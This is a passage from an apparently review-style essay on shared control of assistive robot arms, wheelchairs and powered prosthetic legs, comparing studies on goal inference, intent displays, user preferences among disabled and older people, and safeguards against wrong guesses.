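where D is a table of numbers that says how much each input contributes to each basic movement. Changing modes means swapping one table for another.

Their software builds D from a picture of the scene, using a neural network trained on recordings of people who controlled all the robot's movements directly with a gamepad. The network estimates which movements people tend to make in such a scene. The first axis gets the most likely direction, and the second gets the most likely direction at right angles to it. If people in the recordings usually moved two steps forward for each step right, the first axis drives along that diagonal and the second corrects to either side.

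Two features make this less alarming. The robot's motion is the table multiplied by the user's command, so the robot doesn't move without a command. The table also changes only when the user lets go, never while they are steering. Coloured arrows on the screen show where the robot would end up if the user followed each axis, so the user can see what a push will do before making it. This isn't possible with a blended command.

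In an online experiment, 23 people used four keys to steer a simulated gripper on a flat surface and fetch boxes. They were significantly faster with the adaptive controls, by about 21 seconds per run on average. But they rated the standard controls 1.7 points easier on a scale from 0 to 4, and gave the two almost the same overall score. Some complained that the adaptive controls changed too quickly. Others noticed that the two axes occasionally swapped, so they could not learn which key did what. Four people who practised for another ten minutes became faster and came to find the adaptive controls easier, though still not as easy as the standard ones.

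Goldau and Frese's mapping is a mode that the software changes whenever the user pauses, and people often pause because they are unsure what to do next. The arrows make the change visible, but users have to reread them each time. The simulated gripper had only four basic movements in a two-dimensional scene. A real arm has seven basic movements, and Goldau and Frese expect that conveying its mapping to the user will be a big challenge.

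### What disabled and older users prefer

Most participants in these experiments were young and able-bodied. The few studies with disabled users mostly find that these users like to control the robot themselves, even when doing so is slower.

*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), which Collier and colleagues cite, compared manual and automatic control of a robot arm over three weeks in ten people with spinal cord injuries. In the automatic mode, the user clicked on an object in a camera picture and the arm fetched it. Over the three weeks, the manual users became much quicker and caught up with the automatic group.

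*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier account of the study by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, gives the satisfaction scores. On a scale from −3 to 3, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00. With only ten people, that difference is too small to mean much, and the automatic group scored higher on the part that measures self-esteem. A stronger result is that people in the automatic group who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (correlation −0.90), while the link was weak in the manual group (−0.30), so people seem to forgive their own mistakes more readily than the robot's.

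Both groups chose the goal themselves, so the study did not test whether people like a robot to infer it. The results suggest that some people want to do more than choose the goal and also enjoy doing the movement.

*Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence of this. Ten people at the US National Veterans Wheelchair Games used a robot arm to measure out popcorn kernels, pour them into a jug and put the lid on. In one version, they steered the arm near an object and then tapped a circle on a touchscreen, and the arm did the delicate part on its own. In the other, they did everything with a joystick.

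| | Tap to hand over | Joystick only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the task | 328 seconds | 940 seconds |
| Average number of mode changes | 17 | 165 |
| Grasped the lid at the first try | 90% | 30% |

Seven of the ten still preferred the joystick. The other three preferred a third arrangement, in which they steered and a researcher, playing the part of the robot, took over whenever they asked. Participants spoke of independence and accomplishment. One felt more independent with the joystick because their own hand steered, even though the robot's gripper did the work. Several liked the idea of automatic help as a backup for when they felt ill or got stuck.

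Styler and colleagues warn that the participants were competitive and sociable, and that everyone used the automatic version first, which may have made the joystick look better. In their later study of 12 power wheelchair users, preferences were more evenly split. Six people preferred the tap-to-hand-over system, five preferred the joystick and one had no preference. The tap-to-hand-over system reduced workload on both kitchen tasks.

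Viswanathan and colleagues studied ten care-home residents aged 62 to 98 with mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Each drove a wheelchair in three modes through five everyday situations, such as entering an elevator and parking at a table. The first mode slowed the chair near obstacles and then stopped it, the second steered around them, and the third drove the whole way by itself. A researcher simulated the software with a second joystick. The residents ranked the modes after each situation, which gave 50 rankings for each pair of modes.

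| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around v. stopping | 28 | 9 | 13 |
| Steering around v. fully automatic | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| Fully automatic v. stopping | 26 | 18 | 6 |

The residents' favourite chair took over the steering without a request whenever it came within 30 centimetres of an obstacle. They liked it better than a chair that stopped and left them to find the way out, which counts against the view that a machine should never change modes unless told to. But the favourite also announced what it was doing, with a spoken "Turning away" and a vibrating joystick, and it already had the resident's destination. The study did not include a chair that intervened silently or one that guessed the destination.

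The residents felt most strongly about choosing the destination themselves. One wanted the chair to go where she chose, "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it hurt nobody. Another grew frustrated when the chair told him to turn and said, "sometimes I would like to go my own way". In the corridor, however, five preferred the automatic mode and only two the steering help. One resident often fell asleep in the automatic mode and worried about forgetting how to drive.

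### Too slow for the people who need it most

The main objection to leaving everything to the user is that people with the least strength have to do the most work. As a person's movement becomes more limited, the input device usually gets simpler and the number of modes grows. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), an experienced owner of a Kinova robot arm said that picking up one piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth took about 45 minutes under manual control. The study's feeding robot took about a minute and a half. In Styler and colleagues' 2024 study, one participant fell asleep partway through the joystick trial.

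Studies of what users want can easily miss such people. Styler and colleagues measured arm and hand function on a scale up to 128. Their participants had a median score of 83, while people who already own a robot arm have a median of 5. Someone who can drink from a cup unaided may enjoy the challenge of pouring popcorn by joystick more than someone who has to use a joystick for every meal.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found some evidence of this difference. Ten people with impaired mobility ate fruit from a fork held by a robot. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose the food, the fork's angle for spearing it, the fork's angle for approaching the mouth, and when to approach. In other versions, the robot made one of these decisions. Participants showed no clear preference between the versions, and neither did eight more who watched videos. But the six with the most limited movement gave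 significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy than the other four. One of them, whose injury was at the very top of the spine, wanted to give one command and have the robot "decide everything else".

That person still wanted to give the command. In all of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' versions, the user first chose a food with a few words or the press of a switch, without steering. So the user can still choose the goal when the robot controls the movement, and most of the complaint about slowness concerns the movement. However, the robot must recognise what the user names. Styler and colleagues' arm relied on printed tags stuck to the objects, and a blurred tag delayed the help in two of ten trials. This approach also leaves out people who can't easily specify a goal, such as some users of brain implants.

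Trials outside the laboratory suggest that users should be able to vary how much the robot does. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati et al., 2025), five people with motor impairments and a community researcher, a disabled member of the project, used the robot to eat meals of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. One community researcher then ate ten meals with it at home over five days. When problems arose that the designers had not planned for, users got past them by taking more control themselves.

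Users can also set the robot's behaviour in advance. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), all 17 participants, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjusted the robot's help until they reached a setting that suited them. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) reports that people kept a strong sense of agency over a robot that acted alone if they had programmed it themselves. For risky jobs, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they wanted more direct control. Programming also takes effort, but the user can do it once, when they feel well enough.

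The right amount of help can also change within a week. One care-home resident with Parkinson's disease would choose the automatic wheelchair when his symptoms made movement difficult, but said "in other times, I want to do it myself". Letting him choose how much the chair helps would add another mode, and he would have to remember which setting he had chosen.

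## Is the goal enough, or must the user see the path or the alternatives?

A robot that infers the user's goal could mark only the object it rates most likely, or it could show the probability it assigns to each possible goal and the path it is about to follow. Showing more should reduce surprises, but it also draws more of the user's attention away from the task. In one experiment, Brooks and Szafir found that marking the goal did little unless the display also showed the arm's path. In another, however, Belsare and colleagues found that marking the goal was enough, and that showing the robot's other candidate goals brought no reliable gain.

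The disagreement depends on the difference between legible motion, which reveals the robot's goal, and predictable motion, which someone who already knows the goal can foresee. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) equates the most predictable path with the one that minimizes a cost function, usually the shortest path.

Knowing the goal therefore doesn't always make the robot's movement predictable. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that replans abruptly, jitters or recovers from an error in an implausible way. Of the questions Earl Wiener's pilots asked, a goal marker helps answer "what is it doing?" but may not answer "what will it do next?"

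### The goal with and without the path

Brooks and Szafir suspected that people resist shared control partly because a robot arm can seem to be making a mistake when it is helping. If a joint is near its limit, the arm may have to move briefly away from the object the user wants, and the user may conclude that it has inferred the wrong goal.

Twenty-seven people used a Fetch robot to grasp four objects spread out on a table. They steered with a PlayStation controller that had one mode for the hand's position and another for its angle. The robot estimated the probability of each way of grasping each object, and added these up to get the probability that the object was the goal. When an object passed 50 percent, the robot began to help by following a grasp that an expert had demonstrated, which took the hand through two or three set positions.

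Participants wore a HoloLens, which showed a letter telling them which object to grasp next. One group of nine saw only the letter. Another nine also saw a sphere around the object the robot had inferred to be their goal. The last nine saw the sphere and a row of virtual grippers at the positions the robot's hand had yet to pass through. Everyone grasped the four objects without help, then again with the robot's share of control, α, set to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99 in random order.

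The researchers measured the share of each successful reach in which the person gave no command, and took this as a sign of willingness to let the robot control the movement. After each round, participants rated how well they understood the robot's movement, how well they could predict it, and how usable the system was.

| | No display | Goal only | Goal and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reach without steering | 33% | 39% | 58% |
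| Predictability (1 to 5) | 2.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 63 | 65 | 77 |

People who saw both the goal and the path steered significantly less than people with no display (p = 0.010) and found the robot significantly more predictable (p = 0.031). People who saw only the goal did not differ reliably from those with no display on either measure. The differences in usability could be due to chance. At the higher settings, the robot's help reduced the number of commands participants gave. They gave 89 commands per grasp without help, 85 when α was 0.25, 65 when it was 0.5 and 44 when it was 0.99.

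Brooks and Szafir conclude that users may need to understand both the target and the route before they will cooperate with the robot. The evidence that the path helps is fairly good, but the evidence that the goal alone does not help is much weaker because the groups were small. The published averages and test statistics imply a standard error of about 8 percentage points for the difference between any two groups. The 6-point gain from the goal marker could therefore be anything from an 11-point loss to a 23-point gain, and the upper end nearly matches the 25-point gain from the full display.

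The researchers tested each display against no display but did not report a test between the two displays. By the same calculation, the 19-point difference between them would be barely significant if this were the only comparison (p is about 0.03), but not after a correction for comparing all three groups. No participant saw the path without the goal. The virtual grippers led to the object, so they would have revealed the goal even without the sphere.

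### One guess or all of them, in pictures or in speech

Belsare and colleagues used a single controller and changed only what the user saw or heard. Each of the 25 participants tried all six versions. In one they steered a Kinova arm without help, in another the arm helped without feedback, and in the other four it helped and communicated its guess.

Two of these four versions used a tablet that showed the table from above. The simple picture had one box around the object with the highest confidence score. The full picture had a box around every candidate, with its name, its score and a colour from red (low confidence) to green (high confidence). The other two used headphones. The simple audio version named an object whenever the robot's guess changed. The full one read out the name and score of every candidate above 40 percent.

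Participants did two tasks. In the shelving task, they put sports drinks on the upper shelf and bottles of mustard on the lower one. In the sorting task, they picked a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can out of six objects in a cluttered space and put each in the right recycling bin.

The researchers calculated how much of the time the robot's guess matched the object the participant was supposed to be moving. They also counted how often the guess changed during a trial, and they call this count "corrective inputs", though it doesn't measure pushes on the joystick. The software interpreted the joystick the same way throughout, so any improvement had to come from people steering differently.

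All four kinds of feedback improved agreement and made the robot's guess change less often in both tasks, compared with help that gave no feedback. The four did not differ reliably on either measure. The guess changed least often with the two pictures, but their advantage over speech was small enough to be chance. Belsare and colleagues conclude that users who know the robot's current goal coordinate well with it and don't need to know its full belief.

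The effects on trust were less consistent. On a scale from 1 to 7, only the simple picture in the sorting task raised trust significantly compared with help without feedback, from 4.56 to 5.52. The researchers infer that the right amount of information depends on the task. However, the same picture raised trust almost as much in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28 (a gain of 0.88 compared with 0.96), although this gain was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the simple picture builds trust in one task and not the other.

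The preferences are better evidence that the task matters:

| Preferred version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 52% | 16% |
| Simple picture | 24% | 48% |
| Simple speech | 12% | 16% |
| Full speech | 0% | 8% |
| Help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| No help | 4% | 8% |

One participant liked the confidence scores in the shelving task because they explained how the robot was reasoning, but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." The sorting task had six objects on the table, so the full picture had more boxes, names and numbers, and the participant also had more objects to watch. *Designing Intent* (2025) similarly argues that each extra piece of information about a factory robot takes attention, so designers should show only the robot's current state during busy moments and leave its longer-range plans for when people have attention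 to spare.

After both tasks, participants rated pictures significantly higher than speech for understanding the robot's plan and for trusting it. A picture stays on the screen until the user has time for it, and it shows where the object is. Speech plays while the user is steering, whether or not they have time to listen, and announcements pile up when the robot's guess changes quickly. One participant found the full speech so distracting that they couldn't concentrate. But a few people liked the simple speech best because they could keep their eyes on the objects. Belsare and colleagues recommend using sound sparingly, for short cues when the guess changes.

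Participants knew which version they were trying, which may have influenced their ratings. The robot's logs are less susceptible to this bias, but people who expected a display to help may have steered more carefully.

### Why the results differ

The most convincing explanation is that the two arms moved differently. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* uses a controller that Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*. The controller's contribution to the movement always points straight from the gripper to the guessed object. The joysticks controlled only the gripper's position, so participants didn't have to think about its angle. Someone who saw a box around the bottle could therefore work out which way the controller would push the gripper.

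In the headset experiment, a sphere around the houseplant did not show which side the robot would approach from or how its hand would turn on the way. If the arm swung wide to reach the first position of the demonstrated grasp, the movement could seem to contradict the sphere. The virtual grippers removed this doubt.

Hoegerman and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. Their robot helped along direct lines toward the likely objects, and their display gave each object's probability but no path. People still steered less when they could see the display, so a user may well let go without seeing the path, at least when the path is simple. But because the display gave the probabilities of all the objects, the study can't show whether the top guess alone would have been enough.

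The controllers also differed in how easily the guess changed. The one that Belsare and colleagues used gives each object the score

score = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

where agreement measures how closely the user's push points at the object. The score has no memory of earlier pushes. Suppose the mug is 40 centimetres from the gripper and the tissues are 35 centimetres away, in directions 30 degrees apart. With distances in metres, a full push straight at the mug scores 0.30 + 0.47 = 0.77 for the mug and 0.26 + 0.49 = 0.75 for the tissues, so the robot helps toward the mug. When the user lets go, the agreement term drops to zero for both objects. The tissues now lead by 0.49 to 0.47, and the arm turns toward them.

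With such a controller, the user can adjust the joystick until the box on the screen is around the right object, and notice at once if it jumps. This would improve agreement and reduce the number of changes even if the user had no idea how the arm would move. Brooks and Szafir's system built up its probabilities over the whole reach and treated the user's goal as fixed, so its guess was probably steadier and a marker would have added less information. The four objects were also spread out, and the arm's movement may have made the goal fairly obvious.

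The two studies also measured different things, and both could be right. A user might see a box around the correct object but keep steering because the arm might knock something over on the way. Agreement would then be high even though the user had handed over little control. Brooks and Szafir do not report how often the robot's guess was right, and Belsare and colleagues do not report how often people let go, so neither study can rule this out.

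Letting go of the joystick is an imperfect measure of understanding. When α was 0.25, the arm moved at only a quarter of its speed if the participant stopped steering, so participants had a good reason to continue. Some people also like to steer. In the 2025 study of the straight-line controller, three of the 18 participants preferred unaided steering in every task and pushed the joystick harder than average, although the training had encouraged them to trust the robot when it was right. Collier and colleagues also found that people feel less in control as the robot's share of control grows, so a display that leads users to hand over more may not make them happier.

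Differences in study design could also explain much of the disagreement. Belsare and colleagues compared each person with themselves, which removes differences in how much people steer. Brooks and Szafir compared separate groups of nine people. If the goal marker's true effect was the 6 points they observed, an experiment like theirs would need about 135 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The people who rated the robot's predictability with the goal marker had also never used its help without the marker, so they could not compare the two.

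In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people whether each of 14 robot arm movements would hit blocks on a table. They were right 76 percent of the time when a headset drew the planned movement over the real table, 66 percent when a monitor showed it, and 60 percent when they watched the arm move and could press a stop button. The monitor was not reliably better than watching the arm. People took 62 percent less time with the headset than with the monitor, where they had to turn a three-dimensional model with a mouse and keyboard to see it from different sides.

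So a headset is a good way to show a path. *Exploring AI-enhanced Shared Control for an Assistive Robotic Arm* (2023) suggests a likely reason, that users find it harder to match a cue to the arm's movement when the cue is outside the arm's own space. A box around a bottle is easy to read on a flat picture, though, and a sphere around the real bottle should be at least as easy, so the headset should have helped Brooks and Szafir's goal marker unless the sphere was often outside the HoloLens's narrow field of view.

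### When the alternatives matter

Mullen and colleagues argue that showing only the top guess is not enough when the robot needs guidance. In their example of the cup and the shelves, the robot is unsure only about which shelf to choose. A user who doesn't know this may spend effort steering the arm toward the shelves, although it would go there anyway. If the display shows that both shelves are still candidates, the user can wait until the paths divide and then give one push up or down.

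A single marker doesn't show how confident the robot is. If the robot gives the upper shelf a probability of 0.51 and the lower shelf 0.49, the marker goes on the upper shelf and looks the same as it would at 0.99. A user who wants the upper shelf might let go too early, while one who wants the lower shelf might think they have to overcome a firm decision when a slight push would be enough.

The finding that the full belief added nothing doesn't contradict this argument. Participants in the shelving and sorting tasks were watching the arm and steering it toward one object at a time, so they were giving the robot new evidence whether or not they knew it was unsure. Mullen and colleagues had in mind a user who has turned to something else and needs to know whether to come back. Their experiment didn't measure how much the alternatives contributed, because the headset showed them together with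 the paths.

Another option is for the robot to name one guess and wait for an answer. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that watches the user steer and asks a vision-language model several times in parallel what the user's goal is. The system speaks a guess only if enough of the answers agree, and the user accepts or rejects it with a key. If the user accepts, the robot carries out that step alone and returns control. Otherwise, the user keeps steering until the next guess.

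Thirteen able-bodied people used CASPER for tasks with several steps, such as taking things from a shelf. They succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when they steered without help and 40 and 45 percent with two older ways of inferring the goal. They saw neither the alternatives nor the path, but reported less workload and more satisfaction than with the other methods. Asking for confirmation was only one of several differences between CASPER and the other methods. CASPER also guessed the goal more accurately, so the study can't show whether asking would be enough for a robot that guesses less well.

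The question works because the system asks it at a natural break, before the robot starts a task such as pouring pasta into a pot. In blended control, the guess can change several times during one reach, and a question each time would be as tiresome as the full speech that hardly anyone in Belsare and colleagues' study preferred. The robot also learns little from a "no" when there are many candidate goals, since it rules out only one. A display could instead show the top guess most of the time and add a second when the two are about equally likely and their paths are about to diverge. This would keep the display simple on a cluttered table and show the alternatives when input from the user would help most. No one seems to have tested this design against the simple and full displays.

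### An experiment that could settle it

An experiment could settle much of the disagreement by combining the two designs. It would use one controller and vary the goal display (none, the top guess, or all the guesses with their probabilities) separately from the path display (on or off). This gives six combinations, including the path without a goal marker, which Brooks and Szafir left for later work. A complete path would reveal the goal, so the path-only version should show only the next few centimetres.

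The robot's route should vary as well. In half of the reaches, the arm would go straight to the object, and in the other half it would swing around an obstacle or approach from an unexpected side. The objects should sometimes be far apart and sometimes close together, because a goal marker adds more information when the arm's movement is ambiguous.

The researchers would record the measures from both studies: how often the robot's guess matches the user's goal, how often the guess changes, how much of the reach people leave to the robot, and how predictable and trustworthy they find it. They should report how much people leave to the robot separately for right and wrong guesses, since leaving the reach to a robot with the wrong goal is a mistake and not a sign of cooperation. In a simulation, where it is safe to stop the arm, they could pause halfway through the reach and ask which object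 the robot is heading for, as Liu and colleagues did, and where its hand will be in two seconds. The second question would directly test whether people can predict the path.

Each participant should try several displays, to avoid small separate groups. But someone who has seen the path a few times may learn the robot's habits and no longer need to see it, so the order of the displays must vary and the approaches must change between rounds. Some participants should be people who find a joystick tiring, because they have more reason than students to let go of it.

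If the explanation based on the arm's route is right, showing the path should make people let go more when the arm takes a detour and matter little when it goes straight. Designers could then often do without a headset by having the arm take the route people expect, and show the path only when the arm can't. If the path helps just as much on straight reaches, Brooks and Szafir's conclusion would apply much more widely, and a tablet showing a box around the bottle would leave out something users need.

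## What happens when the robot guesses wrong

If the user lets go of the joystick when the robot has inferred the wrong goal, the arm keeps reaching for that goal. Mode confusion does the most harm in this situation, so each remedy should be judged by whether it protects the user even then.

### How a robot settles on the wrong goal

The robot can guess wrong even when its software has no fault. When two objects are close together, a push toward one is also nearly a push toward the other, so evidence about which one the user wants builds slowly. A few bad readings from a tremor or a slip can then make the wrong object seem more likely.

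Robots also guess wrong when the user changes their mind, because many keep counting the earlier pushes. A designer can reduce this problem by having the robot assume, before every push, a small chance that the user has just switched objects. If that chance is 5 percent and each push multiplies the odds by 1.5, as in the earlier example, the probability the robot gives the mug never rises above 0.91, however long the user steers toward it. Four pushes toward the tissues are then enough to put the tissues ahead. Without this allowance, the user would have to cancel every earlier push toward the mug with a push toward the tissues.

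The drawback is that four bad readings in a row have the same effect as the user changing their mind. Song and colleagues call this the action-noise dilemma, and changing the 5 percent figure cannot remove it.

### A goal that is not on the list

The probabilities in b(g) must add up to one, so the robot has to divide all of the probability among the goals it knows, even if the user wants none of them. Suppose the user is reaching for a salt shaker that the robot has not listed. A typical push has a probability of 0.02 if the user wants the mug and 0.01 if the user wants the tissues. Both probabilities are low, but Bayes' rule uses only their ratio, so the odds on the mug double with every push. Starting from even odds, the robot's belief in the mug reaches 0.97 after five pushes.

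In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) simulated a Jaco arm moving toward a goal that was not on the robot's list. The robot's estimated probability for one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. A controller that set the robot's share of control by that probability would have left the user with no control. Setting the share by distance also failed, because the route passed near a listed goal and the arm turned toward it.

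Their solution is to check whether any listed goal explains the steering well, as well as which one explains it best. Most systems fix β, the constant in the Boltzmann model that sets how closely the robot expects people to steer toward their goal. Zurek and colleagues estimate it for each goal:

β = (n × t) / (2 × detour)

Here t is the number of time steps so far and n is the number of directions in which the arm can move. The detour is the extra cost of the user's path, completed as well as possible from here, over the best path from the start. (They also add a small constant to the detour.) The robot's share of control then depends on β for the likeliest goal:

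α = max(0, 1 − 1/β)

With three directions and ten time steps, a detour of 5 gives a β of 3 and a robot share of two-thirds. With a detour of 15 or more, the robot's share is zero and the user has full control.

Eleven people, most with technical backgrounds, tried this in a simulator with a keyboard. When their goal was on the list, the method did no worse than ordinary blending. When the goal was missing, or when they had to pour from a cup and the robot did not know how to pour, ordinary blending took significantly more key presses and led them further from the intended path, while the new method performed about as well as no help. After five demonstrations of each missing task, the robot learned to assist with it. Until then, participants gave every version low ratings, so although getting control back kept them from having to fight the robot, they still didn't feel that it understood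 them.

Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator reaching for a listed goal can look like someone doing something new, so a user with a strong tremor might lose the help they need most. Another difficulty is that the robot withdraws its help without being asked, which is an indirect mode change, though this is much safer than pulling the user to the wrong object.

In the newer approach of *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, a large language model adds goals to the list as the scene changes, so that picking up a sponge adds "clean the plate". If the user's steering fits none of the proposed goals, the robot returns full control. Updating the list should make missing goals rarer, but a longer list will also contain more similar goals.

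### Searching for scenes that fail

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) describes a program that searches for scenes in which a robot fails, so that engineers can find them before users do. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used it to test hindsight optimization, Javdani and colleagues' method of helping toward every likely goal.

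The program places bottles on a simulated table and creates a simulated user who steers toward one of them, straying sideways by a chosen amount. It keeps a grid of scenes, with the distance between the bottles along one axis and the user's straying along the other. In each cell it stores the scene that took the robot longest, up to a limit of 10 seconds, and it makes small changes to stored scenes to find new ones. After 10,000 scenes it had filled 63 percent of the cells, compared with 48 percent when the bottles were placed at random.

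Many of the failures were unsurprising, such as when the user steered erratically and two bottles stood close together. But the robot also failed with a user who steered almost perfectly. In one such scene, the user wanted a bottle that stood close behind another. The arm reached the near bottle on the way and stopped there, although the user kept pushing.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two causes. The software assigns a lower cost to a goal once the hand is close to it, so as the arm passes the near bottle, nearly all the belief shifts to that bottle. The simulated user also pushes more gently when close to the next point on the route, and the robot's pull toward the near bottle cancels that push. Removing the drop in cost fixed the problem. A full push also freed the arm, so a real user could always reach the goal eventually but would have to "fight" the robot. They reproduced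 some of the failures on a real arm with a joystick.

Being able to overpower the robot does little to help a user who can't make or hold a full push. Legible motion would not help here either, because one bottle stands behind the other. A marker on the near bottle would at least show the user that the robot was aiming for it.

The proposed fixes all make the robot more cautious. The distance at which the cost drops could depend on how far apart the objects are. The robot could avoid movements that make it very sure of one goal, or it could allow for the user changing their mind. Fontaine and Nikolaidis did not test how users would feel about more cautious help.

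This kind of search complements Rushby's model checking. It only samples scenes, so it cannot prove that a controller is free of failures, but it treats the controller as a black box and could test assistants built on large language models. It measures how long a reach takes, not whether the user would be surprised. An engineer could also simulate the user's expectations and search for the scenes in which the user is wrong about the robot's goal for the longest time.

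Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) made the search more efficient in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* by training a model to predict how each scene would turn out. They also reproduced failures in real interactions. A follow-up, *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024), uses the highest probability that the robot gives to any wrong goal as one axis of the grid. This separates failures caused by a wrong guess from those in which the robot guessed correctly. The distinction matters for displays because a marker on the right object would reassure the user even when the robot arm was about to fail for some other reason.

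### Wrong guesses in a prosthetic leg

The best measurements of how a wrong guess affects a person come from powered prosthetic legs. A powered knee has separate modes for level ground, ramps and stairs, and many experimental legs use muscle signals and sensors to choose the mode. If the leg chooses the wrong mode, the wearer has a fraction of a second to react and may already have their weight on it.

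NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014) describes an experiment in which Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and Helen Huang deliberately caused errors in a powered knee. Five able-bodied people and two above-knee amputees wore it. The researchers varied the type of error, how long it lasted and when in the step it occurred.

Wearers did not notice some errors, particularly brief ones and ones that occurred while the leg was carrying no weight. Errors were most likely to upset balance when they made the knee do much more or much less mechanical work than the step required. For example, if the leg misclassifies walking as standing when the heel lands, the knee bends too little, and if it misclassifies walking as climbing a ramp, the knee can bend so far that it seems about to buckle.

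Even when the robot guesses correctly, switching modes at the wrong moment can make the wearer feel unsteady. Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015), in *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses*, had equal numbers of able-bodied people and amputees walk onto and off an 8-degree ramp, 120 times each, while wearing a safety harness. They switched the knee's mode at ten points across two steps. Everyone completed every transition without stopping. Some people felt unsteady, but only when the switch came outside a window of three or four phases of the step, roughly from just before the prosthetic foot left the ground until it landed again.

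The wearers detected trouble better than the instruments did. They reported feeling unstable in every trial where motion capture found a disturbance, and in some where it found none. Feeling unstable is therefore a prompt and sensitive sign that something is wrong, but it comes only once the error is happening.

The harm an error does depends on which modes the leg confuses. According to the review *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, the effects range from poorly matched assistance to a catastrophic loss of balance. The worst errors confuse very different activities, such as walking on level ground and going down stairs. Another review, *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, reports that the most common error is confusing ramps with level ground, which are more alike. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction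 of Locomotor Activities* identifies errors at transitions, such as the top of a staircase, as the most likely to cause injury. Errors during steady walking are harder for the wearer to anticipate and more frustrating.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show these differences. Published accuracies range from 75 to 99 percent. In *Simultaneous Locomotion Mode Classification and Continuous Gait Phase Estimation for Transtibial Prostheses* (2024), a system for below-knee prostheses reached 99.1 percent for able-bodied walking, and its only errors were confusing one walking speed with another. With a prosthesis, it also mistook a gentle upward ramp for level ground about 2.5 percent of the time. An accuracy of 99 percent could be excellent if the remaining errors were all of this kind, but dangerous if they all came at the top of the stairs.

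Many commercial legs avoid the problem by having the wearer choose the mode with a key fob or a special movement. Zhang and colleagues call these methods cumbersome and sometimes unreliable. Another approach is to remove the separate modes. The controller in *A Mode-Unified, Continuous, and Biomimetic Control Strategy* (2026) adjusts the leg's movement continuously with the slope, from level ground to ramps and stairs. Ten people tested it, some of them on a ramp and a staircase whose slopes were not in the data used to develop it. With this design, a small error in estimating the slope should produce a slightly wrong step rather than one meant for different ground.

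### When letting go counts as agreement

An ordinary powered wheelchair stops when the driver lets go of the joystick. Some recent robot arms instead treat a released joystick as a sign that the user agrees with the robot's guess. Hoegerman and colleagues reason that "because the human released control the robot must be correct". Someone used to a wheelchair may therefore let go to stop the arm but set it moving.

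Liu and colleagues use the strongest form of this rule, in which the robot takes full control when the user releases the joystick. Their published formula has no confidence condition for this case, so a robot that gives the mug a probability of 0.51 and the tissues 0.49 would go from a 0.4 share of control to full control if the user's hand slipped.

A release is good evidence that the robot guessed right only if the user knew what the robot had inferred and let go on purpose. Suppose the robot puts the probability that the user wants the mug at 0.7, and a user who can see this lets go in the next few seconds with probability 0.5 if the robot is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. The release then multiplies the odds by five, so the robot's probability should rise to 0.92. If the user also has a 30 percent chance of letting go for an unrelated reason, the probability should rise only to 0.80. If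 the user cannot tell what the robot has inferred, as with ordinary assistance toward objects close together, the probability should not rise at all.

People let go of a joystick because of a spasm, tiredness, a ringing phone or a fright. Fright is the worst case, because if the arm swings unexpectedly toward the wrong cup and the user flinches and lets go, the robot treats this as consent and continues the movement that caused the flinch. Liu and colleagues' arm could move at up to 5 centimetres a second, fast enough to cover the 8 centimetres between its two target boxes in less than two seconds.

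Getting control back can take time too, because the robot's share in Hoegerman and colleagues' system falls only step by step when the user pushes again. If the share has reached 0.9 and falls by 0.01 at each of 50 readings a second, the arm will keep moving toward the wrong object for 0.8 seconds after the user starts pushing fully the other way, until the robot's share drops to half.

Designers have several possible safeguards:

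- **Require confidence.** The robot could take over after a release only if its belief is high and, as in Zurek and colleagues' method, the goal explains the user's steering well. This stops an undecided robot but not one that is confident and wrong.
- **Ask.** CASPER names its guess and waits for the user to press a key, so a startled user who does nothing has agreed to nothing. The extra press is a burden for some users.
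- **Slow down.** An arm that continues at half speed gives the user twice as long to notice a mistake.
- **Stop.** An arm that moves only while the user pushes, as in Collier and colleagues' experiment, is the safest after an accidental release. But the user must then hold the joystick for the whole reach, which is much of the effort that the help was meant to save.

A sensible combination would have the robot continue slowly after the user lets go, stop just short of touching anything, and wait for a small push before grasping. The user could rest for most of the reach, and a wrong guess would leave the gripper beside the wrong cup without knocking it over. This is a design suggestion, not an experimental finding. None of the experiments with these release rules induced accidental releases, and nobody seems to have compared the safeguards with one another.

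### Correcting the robot or persuading the user

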